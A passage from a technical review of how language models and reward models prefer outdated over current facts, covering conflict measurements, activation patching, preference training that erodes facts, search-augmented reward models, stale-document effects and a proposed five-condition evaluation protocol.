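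These wrong-way switches show how often rewording alone can reverse a close comparison. In Llama, the date helped more than twice as often as it hurt. In the smallest Qwen model, the two rates were almost equal, so many of its apparent conflicts may be near-ties. The date's average effect was also small. The paper's elicitation gap (EG), the average rise in the newer name's score when the question includes a date, was between 0.09 and 0.18. A rise of that size multiplies the probability of a typical token by 1.09 to 1.20.

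The filter is weaker evidence of knowledge than it may appear, because it averages over tokens. Suppose a name has three tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.1% and each of the others 90%, because they complete a familiar name. The average log probability is

(log 0.001 + 2 × log 0.9) / 3 ≈ −2.4,

which passes, although the model would produce the whole name less than once in a thousand attempts. A never-true name would be a useful control here too.

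The newer name isn't always the current one either. One record covers the French presidency passing from Nicolas Sarkozy to François Hollande in 2012, and both names are wrong answers to "Who is the head of state of France?" in 2026, as with Ronaldo's two former clubs in TempLAMA. The conflict rates therefore measure a preference for the older of two successive answers, which may both be outdated. The researchers had not finished checking a sample of 200 records by hand, so the records may still contain errors from Wikidata.

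Putting the year in front of the plain question switched 61% to 81% of the conflicts to the newer name, while an instruction to answer with the most up-to-date fact switched only 15% to 42%. The first range is high partly because the researchers had identified the conflicts with a similar date cue. If reward models behave similarly, stating the date should work better than asking for the current answer.

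When the models wrote freely, they rarely gave either name. On conflicts the researchers set aside for testing, the models answered the plain question with the newer name in 0% to 21% of cases and the older one in 0% to 10%. Many other outputs named no one, such as "The head of state of Sri Lanka is the President." A reward model scores existing responses, so comparing two given names is closer to its task than writing freely is.

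### Different models conflict on different facts

Conflicts were most common for heads of state, at 6.6% to 23.5% of changes depending on the model, though this group had only 183 records. The affected facts mostly differed between the four models. Of the 1,287 changes that produced a conflict in at least one model, only six did so in all four.

Mistral and Llama shared 193 conflicts, while the two Qwen models shared only 38, despite having the same architecture and training data. The researchers suggest that having similarly recent training data matters more than belonging to the same model family. However, Mistral and Llama also had more conflicts to share. If the conflicts had fallen at random, the expected overlaps would have been

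524 × 642 / 8,734 ≈ 39 for Mistral and Llama, and 209 × 318 / 8,734 ≈ 8 for the two Qwen models.

Both actual overlaps are about five times what chance would produce, so they don't show that recency matters more than family. They also mean that a list of conflicts found in one base model would miss many of those in another, so someone testing a reward model would need to measure the conflicts in the base model it was built from.

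### Where the date takes effect inside the model

Each layer of these language models reads and changes a list of numbers called the residual stream, then passes it on. To find where the date affects the choice of name, the researchers ran a model on the dated question, copied its residual stream at the question's last token, and inserted the copy into a run on the plain question. They did this one layer at a time. This is called activation patching, and the answer-flip rate (AFR) is the share of conflicts in which it puts the newer name ahead.

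The AFR was 72% to 85% at the most effective layer. It was close to zero in roughly the first 60% of layers, then rose sharply. Several neighbouring layers worked almost as well as the best one, so the effect is spread across a region of the model rather than confined to a single layer.

In a further experiment, temporal attractor steering (TAS), the researchers averaged the change that a date made to the residual stream over many conflicts. They then added a multiple of that average to runs on plain questions, without copying anything from the dated version of the same question. As a control, they added a random change of the same size.

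| Model | Conflicts switched by TAS | Conflicts switched by a random change |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 51.5% | 25.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 61.7% | 17.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 29.3% | 24.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.2% | 31.2% |

In the Qwen models, the direction of the change clearly mattered. In Mistral and Llama, a random change did nearly as well, which suggests that many of their conflicts were comparisons so close that almost any change could reverse them. TAS also did some damage to comparisons without a conflict. The share of these that kept the same result, which the paper calls preservation accuracy (PA), was 79% to 85% on questions set aside for testing.

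The researchers also trained a simple classifier to recognise conflicts from the residual stream. Its AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Asking each question with and without a date is therefore still the practical way to find conflicts.

The layer results may not carry over to a reward model. In the language models, the researchers changed the residual stream at the end of the question, before any name appeared. A scalar reward model usually computes its score at the end of the response, after it has processed the name. To adapt the method, a researcher could patch from a dated prompt into an undated one, keep the response fixed, and check whether the reward margin changes sign.

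### Preference training that made facts worse

Training on preferences can also change which facts a model gives. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, studied this on AToKE, a benchmark of facts that change over time. One case is the footballer Brian Kidd, who played for Manchester United from 1967 to 1974 and for Arsenal from 1974 to 1976. Its questions cover the older and the newer fact, each with and without explicit years, and the overall score is the average accuracy on these four kinds.

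Yamamoto and Kawahara first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on paraphrased sentences and questions about 8,819 such cases, which raised its overall score from 0.086 to 0.885. They then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on pairs of chosen and rejected responses without a separate reward model. DPO makes the chosen response more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it is under a fixed copy of the chatbot from before this training.

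The 387,287 pairs covered older and newer facts but did not pair an older fact with a newer one. The chosen response was the correct answer for the period in the question, and the rejected response was the chatbot's own answer. Because the chatbot had already learned most of the facts, 85.2% of the rejected responses were also correct and differed from the chosen ones only in style.

Suppose the question is about Kidd's club in 1975, the chosen response is "Arsenal F.C." and the rejected one is "Brian Kidd played for Arsenal F.C." Both responses name the same club, so the pair can't teach the chatbot which club is right. But standard DPO lowers the probability of the whole rejected sentence, including the correct club. Yamamoto and Kawahara conclude that repeating this over hundreds of thousands of pairs suppressed knowledge the chatbot had just gained. Its overall score fell to 0.738.

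Their corrected method, SD-DPO, uses another language model to identify the pairs that differ only in style, then reverses the preference in those pairs. If p is the share of pairs with a real factual difference, each reversed pair gets the weight p / (1 − p). Here that is 0.148 / 0.852 ≈ 0.174. In 1,000 pairs, the pull of style is then

148 × 1 − 852 × 0.174 ≈ 0,

assuming that style differs in the same way in every pair. The cancellation holds exactly only at the start of training. With this method, the overall score rose to 0.982.

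| Base model | Facts asked about | Before preference training | Standard DPO | SD-DPO |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Newer | 0.892 | 0.620 | 0.987 |
| | Older | 0.878 | 0.855 | 0.976 |
| Qwen3-8B | Newer | 0.853 | 0.362 | 0.882 |
| | Older | 0.836 | 0.608 | 0.899 |
| Gemma4-E2B | Newer | 0.685 | 0.629 | 0.916 |
| | Older | 0.683 | 0.716 | 0.916 |

In all three models, standard DPO hurt performance on newer facts more than on older ones. Llama lost 27 points on newer facts and only 2 on older ones. This may be because the older facts had more support from the original pretraining. Before the added training, Llama correctly answered 14.7% of the questions about older facts and 2.5% of those about newer facts. The experiment did not test this explanation, but if it is right, badly built preference pairs could push a chatbot towards outdated answers even when no label favours them.

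The score of 0.982 probably overstates SD-DPO's accuracy. Its answers averaged 272 words, and 18% exceeded 1,000, mostly because the model kept repeating a sentence or two. The grader, a language model, accepted any answer that named the right club and contained nothing contradictory, even if it was repetitive. Each AToKE result also comes from a single training run. The fall under standard DPO is more convincing because it appeared in all three models, though in Gemma it was only one point overall. Gemma also had the smallest share of pairs that differed only in style, about 27%.

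Training on the same pairs might affect a scalar reward model differently. Its loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so the effect of a fact that appears in both responses should largely cancel out. The reward model would then learn to prefer the style of the chosen responses without necessarily losing the fact.

Pairs like these would also ruin a test. Suppose a tester takes current responses from an answer key and uses unchecked responses from an old chatbot as the outdated ones. If 85% of the chatbot's responses are correct, a reward model that always prefers the answer key's style would get a perfect score that reveals nothing about its knowledge. The tester should match the wording of the two responses and also confirm that every outdated response contains the outdated answer. Pairs of correct responses in different styles are still useful as a separate control, because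 any consistent preference between them measures the effect of style.

### A margin that depends on the date

Siavoshian and colleagues measure a language model's preference between two answers to question q as a function of the date t:

m(t) = log P(new answer | q, t) − log P(old answer | q, t).

This is the date control's margin, but with log probabilities instead of reward scores. The paper's separate figures for the two sides of 100 updates imply that both signs were right in 93.8% to 94.8% of cases.

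The model reached this level after training with a loss that uses the margin directly:

loss = max(0, μ + m(before)) + max(0, μ − m(after)).

The loss reaches zero only when the old answer leads by at least μ before the change and the new one leads by at least μ afterwards. In the invented board-game example, the reward margin was −1.4 in March and −0.8 in October. With μ = 0.5, the March term is zero and the October term is 1.3, so only the October term, when JinxO should have won, would contribute to training. In a smaller experiment with 25 updates, the margin after the change had the right sign in 38% of cases when the model was given the date without this loss, and in 82% when the loss was added.

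A developer could train a reward model the same way, but the paper's main result is a reason for caution. Both versions of the method failed on 62 pairs of written answers, all about facts that were seven days old, an age excluded from training. The model got 59 of those pairs right when the prompt instead contained the dated records up to the day in question, and all 62 with four retrieved records.

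The failure came partly from having to write the answer and partly from the unfamiliar age. In another test at dates used in training, a simple text match found both written answers correct in 40% of pairs for one version and 47% for the other. At the excluded age, the same kind of match found both answers correct in 18% of pairs for each version. That fell to zero when an AI assistant, which did not know which system had produced each answer, rejected responses that contained the right value but also contradicted it or denied knowing it. The facts were synthetic, and no person independently checked the AI assistant's reviews.

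The equivalent test for a reward model would exclude a range of intervals from training, such as all evaluation dates six to twelve months after a change, and measure the reversal rate only on the excluded dates. High accuracy on the training dates could just mean that the model had memorised which name goes with which date.

### What would link these results to reward models

Many reward models are built from instruction-tuned language models, which *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* excluded. To test whether a reward model inherits its preference between old and new answers, a researcher would need to repeat the paper's measurements on the exact language model it was built from, then score the same names with the reward model. A correlation between the two sets of margins would not be enough to show inheritance, because reward models tend to score common words higher, and a name's fame could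 raise both its probability in the language model and its reward score.

Mistral and Llama have different conflicts, which allows a stronger test. About 331 changes produced a conflict in Mistral but not in Llama, and about 449 in Llama but not in Mistral. A researcher could train a reward model on each base model using the same preference pairs, none of them about these posts. If reward models inherit the conflicts, the Mistral version should favour the older name more often than the Llama version on the 331 changes, and less often on the 449. Both reward models would see the same names and wording, so fame alone could not easily explain this pattern.

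Testing reward models for the damage seen in the AToKE experiment would need a different comparison. A researcher could train one scalar reward model on all the pairs and another only on pairs whose responses differ factually, then compare the two models' reward margins between current and outdated responses with matched wording. To show that a preference for outdated answers also affects a chatbot, the researcher would have to train a chatbot with each reward model and count the outdated names in its written answers.

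## Reward models that can search for the current answer

A reward model with a search tool could look up who coaches Paris Saint-Germain if it never learned the name. The tool should make the model's knowledge cutoff matter less, but only if the model searches, finds a current page and uses that page when scoring. A tester can check this by scoring the same pairs with search off and then on. The table shows invented counts for 200 pairs.

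| | Current answer wins with search | Outdated answer wins with search |
|---|---:|---:|
| Current answer wins without search | 110 | 10 |
| Outdated answer wins without search | 50 | 30 |

With search, the outdated-preference rate falls from 40% (80 of 200) to 20% (40 of 200). Search corrected 50 pairs but turned 10 others from right to wrong, which the two rates alone don't show. The errors in the 50 corrected pairs came from the reward model's parametric knowledge. The 30 pairs that stayed wrong can't be explained without the search log, because the reward model may not have searched at all, or it may have found the current page and still preferred the old answer.

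### Themis, an early reward model with tools

*Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Li, Chai and colleagues, 2023) aimed to remove several limits of ordinary reward models, including their difficulty with current information. Its reward model, Themis, scores one response at a time. Themis first writes a thought about whether it needs a tool, then a call to the tool. The tool's output, called the observation, goes into the context. Themis then writes a rationale based on the observation, and a final layer turns the whole text into one number. This combines the numerical score of a scalar reward model with the written reasoning of an LLM judge.

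Themis had seven tools, including a calculator, a weather service, Wikipedia search and Google. Across eight tasks it picked the better answer 93.3% of the time, compared with 75.6% for a reward model built on the same language model, Vicuna-7B, without tools. Much of the gain came from translation. Wikipedia search raised accuracy only from 92.6% to 93.3%, and on the Google task accuracy fell from 72.4% to 64.9%. When Li and colleagues trained a version on the Google task alone, the tool raised accuracy from 65.1% to 76.1%. The Google task had only 134 test questions, so the fall was about 10 questions and the rise about 15.

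None of the tasks tested a fact that had changed. Even the weather questions name a date, such as 24 June 2023 in New York, so their right answers can't become outdated. The wrong answers were altered versions of the right ones. Themis got 100% of the weather questions right with a tool, but the reward model got 83.5% right without tools, so the tool doesn't account for all of Themis's score. Without tools, the reward model may have detected how the wrong answers had been altered, or learned from training questions about the same cities and dates.

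Li and colleagues also checked whether Themis's scores depended on what the tools returned. They took questions that Themis had ranked correctly and changed the tool's result, for example from "Sunny" to "Raining", so that the answer "Sunny" became wrong. They report only a marginal drop in accuracy, without a figure, which suggests that the scores followed the result. This is useful when the result is current, but if a search returned an old page, the same behaviour would raise the score of the outdated answer.

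Scoring responses separately adds a risk because the reward model can take its search terms from the response. A search for "Bomb Busters Spiel des Jahres" could find a 2025 article confirming that game's win, while a search for "JinxO Spiel des Jahres" could find a 2026 article confirming JinxO's. Both responses would then appear supported.

### RewardAgent compares the responses before it searches

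RewardAgent, the system that Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, built, looks for evidence about the difference between two responses. For a question about the coach of Paris Saint-Germain, it would work as follows:

1. A language model, the "router", reads the question and decides whether to check facts, formal instructions such as a word limit, or both.
2. If it checks facts, a language model lists the factual differences between the responses. Here the only difference is the coach's name.
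3. It writes search queries that could settle the difference.
4. It collects evidence, either from Google or from the language model's own parametric knowledge.
5. It gives each response a factuality score of 0 or 1.
6. It adds this to the score from an ordinary reward model, ArmoRM.

Peng and colleagues gave every part of the sum a weight of 1. If the system checks only facts, the reward margin is therefore

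ArmoRM's margin + (factuality score of the current response − factuality score of the outdated one).

Evidence can move the margin by at most one point. Correct evidence would raise the invented margin of −0.8 for JinxO to +0.2 and reverse the ranking. A margin of −1.5 would rise only to −0.5, so the ranking would stay the same. A developer who replaced ArmoRM would have to choose new weights to suit the new model's range of scores.

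The comparison in step 2 saves searches, but it can miss an outdated answer that both responses share. If both name Thomas Tuchel as the coach, the system has no difference to check. This could happen often when a chatbot with old knowledge writes all the responses.

By default, RewardAgent gets its evidence from the language model's memory rather than from a search. The table compares the two sources of evidence on RM-Bench's chat questions and on JudgeBench's knowledge questions, with ArmoRM alone for reference.

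| System | Source of evidence | RM-Bench, normal | RM-Bench, hard | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ArmoRM alone | None | 76.7% | 34.6% | 51.9% |
| RewardAgent with GPT-4o mini | Parametric knowledge | 86.0% | 60.2% | 68.2% |
| RewardAgent with GPT-4o mini | Google | 84.2% | 59.7% | 60.7% |
| RewardAgent with Llama 3 8B | Parametric knowledge | 79.3% | 53.5% | 52.9% |
| RewardAgent with Llama 3 8B | Google | 76.0% | 49.9% | 55.2% |

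Using Google search lowered accuracy in five of the six comparisons. Peng and colleagues suggest that the search results contained irrelevant material, but they left a detailed analysis for later work. The result is weak evidence about changed facts, because neither benchmark selects for them. On a question whose answer had changed since GPT-4o mini's training, the default version could give the extra point to the outdated response, because the language model would use the former coach's name, recalled from training, as evidence.

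Peng and colleagues also used RewardAgent to choose training pairs for a chatbot, Zephyr-7B. Before this training, the chatbot's accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, was 54.8%. It fell to 51.6% when ArmoRM chose the pairs from the chatbot's own responses and rose to 55.3% when RewardAgent chose them. Checking facts can improve a chatbot's answers as well as a benchmark score. Few of TriviaQA's questions are time-sensitive, so this experiment doesn't test changed facts either.

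### OpenReward learns when to search

*OpenReward* trains a language model to decide when to look something up. The model reads a question and two long responses, then either chooses a search tool or gives a verdict. Each search result is added to the context and can influence the next choice. The process ends when the model names the better response and briefly explains why. The evidence has no fixed weight, unlike RewardAgent's point for factuality, so its effect depends on how the model has learned to use it.

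During training, a correct verdict earns a reward, and a suitable choice of tool earns a bonus only if the verdict is also correct:

reward = verdict reward + 0.5 × tool reward, if the verdict is correct, and no tool reward otherwise.

The researchers removed each part of this rule separately. Without the bonus, the model stopped using the tools and guessed from the responses. When it could earn the bonus with a wrong verdict, it searched far too much. A reward model that can search therefore won't necessarily do so, even after training for accurate verdicts.

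A language model made the training and test pairs by writing a question about a document and answering it twice, with and without the document. The answer written with the document counted as the better one. On the test pairs, the version built on Qwen 2.5 7B chose the better answer 91.3% of the time on average. RM-R1, a generative reward model without tools, reached 68.0% after further training on the same data. Giving tools to untrained judges helped less, raising GPT-4o from 54.1% to 62.8% and DeepSeek-V3.1 from 51.3% to 53.0%.

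OpenReward's 91.3% score may overstate how well it checks facts, because responses written from a document differ from those written without it in detail and style as well as accuracy. Further training raised RM-R1's score from 54.2% to 68.0% without any evidence, so some labels could be predicted from the responses alone.

The rejected responses were not formerly correct answers either. OpenReward would also be poorly equipped for a test that used outdated answers, because its Wikipedia tool searches a copy from 2018. A search for the coach of Paris Saint-Germain could return Thomas Tuchel but not Luis Enrique. A developer could replace the copy with a current one, but the model might then need to learn how to handle pages from different dates.

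Therefore, none of these three systems has been tested on facts that had changed. The best evidence on how models handle such facts comes from language models that write answers, and applying it to reward models is an inference.

### When the evidence is an old page

*Stale-Document Poisoning* measured how often an outdated document makes a language model abandon a correct answer. Its 317 questions concern recommendations or rules that changed in medicine, law, software and the policies of online platforms. Each model answered first without a document. The measure, the poisoning rate, covers only the questions it got right:

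poisoning rate = correct answers lost after reading an outdated document / correct answers without a document.

An unclear answer after the document counts as lost, as well as an outdated one.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% (39 of 51) | 62% (34 of 55) | 35% (17 of 48) | 54% (20 of 37) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% (47 of 55) | 61% (33 of 54) | 25% (12 of 48) | 41% (16 of 39) |
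| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% (37 of 56) | 20% (12 of 60) | 29% (11 of 38) | 42% (20 of 48) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91% (58 of 64) | 35% (26 of 75) | 17% (7 of 42) | 41% (21 of 51) |
| GPT-5.5 | 89% (74 of 83) | 26% (12 of 46) | 11% (2 of 18) | 13% (2 of 15) |

GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly without a document, so knowing the current answer did little to keep it from preferring outdated answers in medicine. Its samples in the other fields are too small to estimate rates precisely. Larger models did not consistently do better than smaller ones.

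The prompt explains part of the effect. The Qwen and Llama rates in the table come from a prompt that described the document as the most current one and instructed the model to follow it over its prior knowledge. With a neutral description and no such instruction, the rate on medical questions was 37% for Qwen2.5-7B and 30% for Llama-3.1-8B. Adding only the instruction raised these to 75% and 66%. A reward model that must base its verdict on retrieved evidence has a similar instruction, so the higher rates may better predict its behaviour.

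Under the same instruction, four of six open-weight models answered all 87 medical questions correctly after reading a current document, and the other two answered 86. But the models followed old documents as well as new ones, much as the judges in the RFC study followed an incomplete record.

Recognising an old document didn't reliably help. In a separate prompt, Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, yet it still lost 35 of 53 correct answers when told to follow those documents. It also labelled 39 of the 87 current documents as superseded, so its labels are weaker evidence that it recognised the outdated ones.

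Ranking search results better can remove some old pages before the model reads them. The researchers tested a rule that weights a page's relevance and recency equally and adds a small bonus for words that announce a replacement. When the dates were right, the rule lowered the poisoning rate by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points in medicine and law, but the rate remained between 53% and 61%. When the dates were wrong, the rule never chose the current document.

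### Old and new pages together

A real search often returns the current page among several misleading ones. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, separated failures to find the right page from failures to use it. They reran each failed question twice, first with only the pages needed for the answer, then with the rest of the search results added. If the model succeeded in the first rerun but failed in the second, they attributed the original failure to distraction. Distraction by conflicting pages was the main cause of failure for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two most accurate systems they tested.

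Search still helped overall. On the questions that Hu and colleagues took from FreshQA, it raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 69.4% to 85.7% and Qwen3-8B's from 26.5% to 34.7%. The percentages imply a sample of only 49 questions.

Hu and colleagues also found a weakness in tests that mix current and outdated documents, including one built from HoH. Nearly all the misleading documents in these tests are older than the correct one, so a model can succeed by always choosing the newest document. Their own test adds newer pages that answer a slightly different question, and unreliable pages that repeat an old claim under a new date.

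The Spiel des Jahres pairs would have the same weakness if the only pages were the announcements for Bomb Busters and JinxO. Adding a later article about Rebirth, which won the 2026 Kennerspiel prize, would make the newest page irrelevant to the question. A reward model that treats the newest page as correct might then lower JinxO's score.

### Finding the page without opening it

Search results usually show a short extract from each page, and a model may answer from these extracts alone. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) describes a case in which GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial model from OpenAI, was asked on 8 August 2026 whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. The model ran one search that included Chriss's name and got 18 results. It opened none of them and confirmed that he was, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March.

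Walters and colleagues collected 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff that developers had reported for any of the tested models. The facts concern sport, company finance, medicines and three other fields. For each of 223 facts, every model received the same ten search results, including the page with the right answer. The share of searches in which a model opened no page varied widely.

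| Model | Opened no page | Accuracy on open questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.6% | 92.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 7.9% | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9.9% | 91.8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 13.4% | 94.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning | 56.5% | 89.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B, without reasoning | 64.6% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.0% | 85.8% |

When Luna used OpenAI's own search tool instead of the fixed results, it opened no pages in 53.6% of searches. Testers therefore can't assume a model will read as much with one search tool as with another.

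The extracts alone were often sufficient, since even models that seldom opened a page had high accuracy. But models gave the outdated answer in 6.4% of cases where they opened no page, and in 1.3% where they opened a page and cited it. The models that opened the fewest pages may also have been worse at using evidence, so this difference alone doesn't show that reading the pages would have prevented the errors.

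Walters and colleagues got stronger evidence by putting the relevant Wikipedia page directly in the prompt for 50 outdated claims about sport. Gemma 4 endorsed none of the claims, down from 14 of 50 when it had to find the page itself. The smaller gpt-oss model went from 11 of 47 to 1 of 50. Qwen3-8B improved less, from 16 of 49 to 8 of 49, so giving it the page often wasn't enough.

To see why, the researchers estimated which football club Qwen3-8B favoured at each layer after the model had read a page about a player's transfer. In the failed cases, the new club led in the earlier part of the upper layers, but the old club overtook it in the last few. This is only a correlation, since the researchers didn't change the layers to test their effect. If a reward model built on such a language model behaves similarly, a current page in its prompt could raise the reward margin without making it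 positive.

Checking a claim is more like scoring a response than answering an open question is, because the model receives a name and must accept or reject it. Search raised accuracy on these checks by 27 to 42 percentage points, which is the best reason to expect it to also help a reward model handle changes after its cutoff.

### Changes that the request doesn't mention

A question like "Who coaches Paris Saint-Germain?" makes it fairly obvious what to look up, but many requests don't. *BLINDTOCHANGE* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tested eight leading models on pairs of questions about the same recent event. One pair is about the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who died on 5 March 2026. The direct question asks whether he is alive. The indirect one asks, without naming him, for veteran British computer scientists who could write a foreword to a book about flaws in programming languages.

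An answer to the indirect question counted as wrong if it recommended Hoare. The researchers kept a question only if the model had recommended the person every time it answered without search, so that leaving the person out when it could search was unlikely to be chance.

At high reasoning effort, nearly all the models answered at least 96.5% of the direct questions about deaths correctly. When each model used its own search tool, the median drop in accuracy from direct to indirect questions about deaths was 27.5 percentage points at high effort and 40.5 at low effort. For people who had left an official post, the drops were 15.0 and 18.7 points. Phukan and colleagues suggest that models check office-holders more readily because officials are routinely replaced.

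Most failures happened because the model never searched for the fact that had changed. When all the models used the same search tool, this accounted for more than 75% of the failures on questions about deaths in 13 of 15 configurations. Even at high effort, Claude Opus 4.7 ran no search for 23% of the indirect questions about deaths. When it searched as often as the other models, it was nearly as accurate as they were.

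A reward model has one advantage here because the response it reads includes the name that might need checking. But it may still check the wrong thing. For example, if only one response recommends Hoare, a system like RewardAgent might search for his views on programming languages and find plenty of support for the recommendation.

A tester could add pairs with indirect prompts, such as "Suggest a head coach based in Paris for a panel on Champions League tactics." One response would suggest Luis Enrique and the other Thomas Tuchel. The tester could then compare the outdated-preference rate on these pairs with the rate on direct questions about the same change, to see whether the reward model searches for changes when the prompt doesn't ask about them. The two groups need separate rates because a request for suggestions can have several good answers.

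### Five conditions for the same pair

These results suggest scoring each pair under five conditions, all with the same question and an evaluation date of 7 October 2026.

| Condition | What the reward model receives | What a preference for Bomb Busters suggests |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence | Only the question and response | It lacks the new fact or ranks it second |
| Current evidence | The announcement that JinxO won in 2026 | It ignores the page or can't use it |
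| Outdated evidence | The announcement that Bomb Busters won in 2025 | The old page overrode its knowledge, if JinxO won without evidence |
| Both | Both announcements and a newer article about Rebirth | It can't tell which page answers the question |
| Live search | A search tool but no pages | The cause depends on the search log |

The first four conditions need no search tool, so they also work for an ordinary scalar reward model. The tester should give the same pages with each response, because scores for different prompts aren't comparable. In the "both" condition, the order of the pages should vary between questions.

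Two rates summarise the effect of supplied evidence. They use the reward margin in place of a written answer:

- The overturn rate is the share of pairs with a positive margin without evidence whose margin becomes negative with the outdated page.
- The repair rate is the share of pairs with a negative margin without evidence whose margin becomes positive with the current page.

In the invented set of 200 pairs, 120 had a positive margin without search and 80 had a negative one. Suppose the outdated page reverses 60 of the 120. The overturn rate is then 50%. If the current page corrects 72 of the 80, the repair rate is 90%. Live search corrected only 50 of those 80, so at least

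72 − 50 = 22

of the 30 remaining errors were ones that the right page would have fixed. For those pairs, the developer should improve how the reward model searches or reads. A better way of weighing evidence would be more useful for errors that persist with the current page in the prompt.

A scalar reward model may have a low repair rate simply because its training prompts never included documents, so adding a page could disturb its scores whatever the page contains. Adding equally long pages to questions about unchanging facts would reveal this, because accuracy on those questions would fall when it should stay the same.

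The date control is useful here too. With an evaluation date of 1 March 2026, the announcement for Bomb Busters is still valid evidence, so the answer "Bomb Busters" should score higher. A reward model that follows any page it receives would be right in March but wrong in October. One that distrusts every old page would wrongly reject Bomb Busters in March.

Scoring three responses under each of the five conditions takes 15 scores per question, or 3,750 for FreshQA's 250 changing questions. Only 750 of these involve a live search. The tester should save the queries, the results and the text of every page the reward model opens, because the same search may return different pages a week later. Another tester can then rerun the pairs with the saved results, as Walters and colleagues did with their fixed set.
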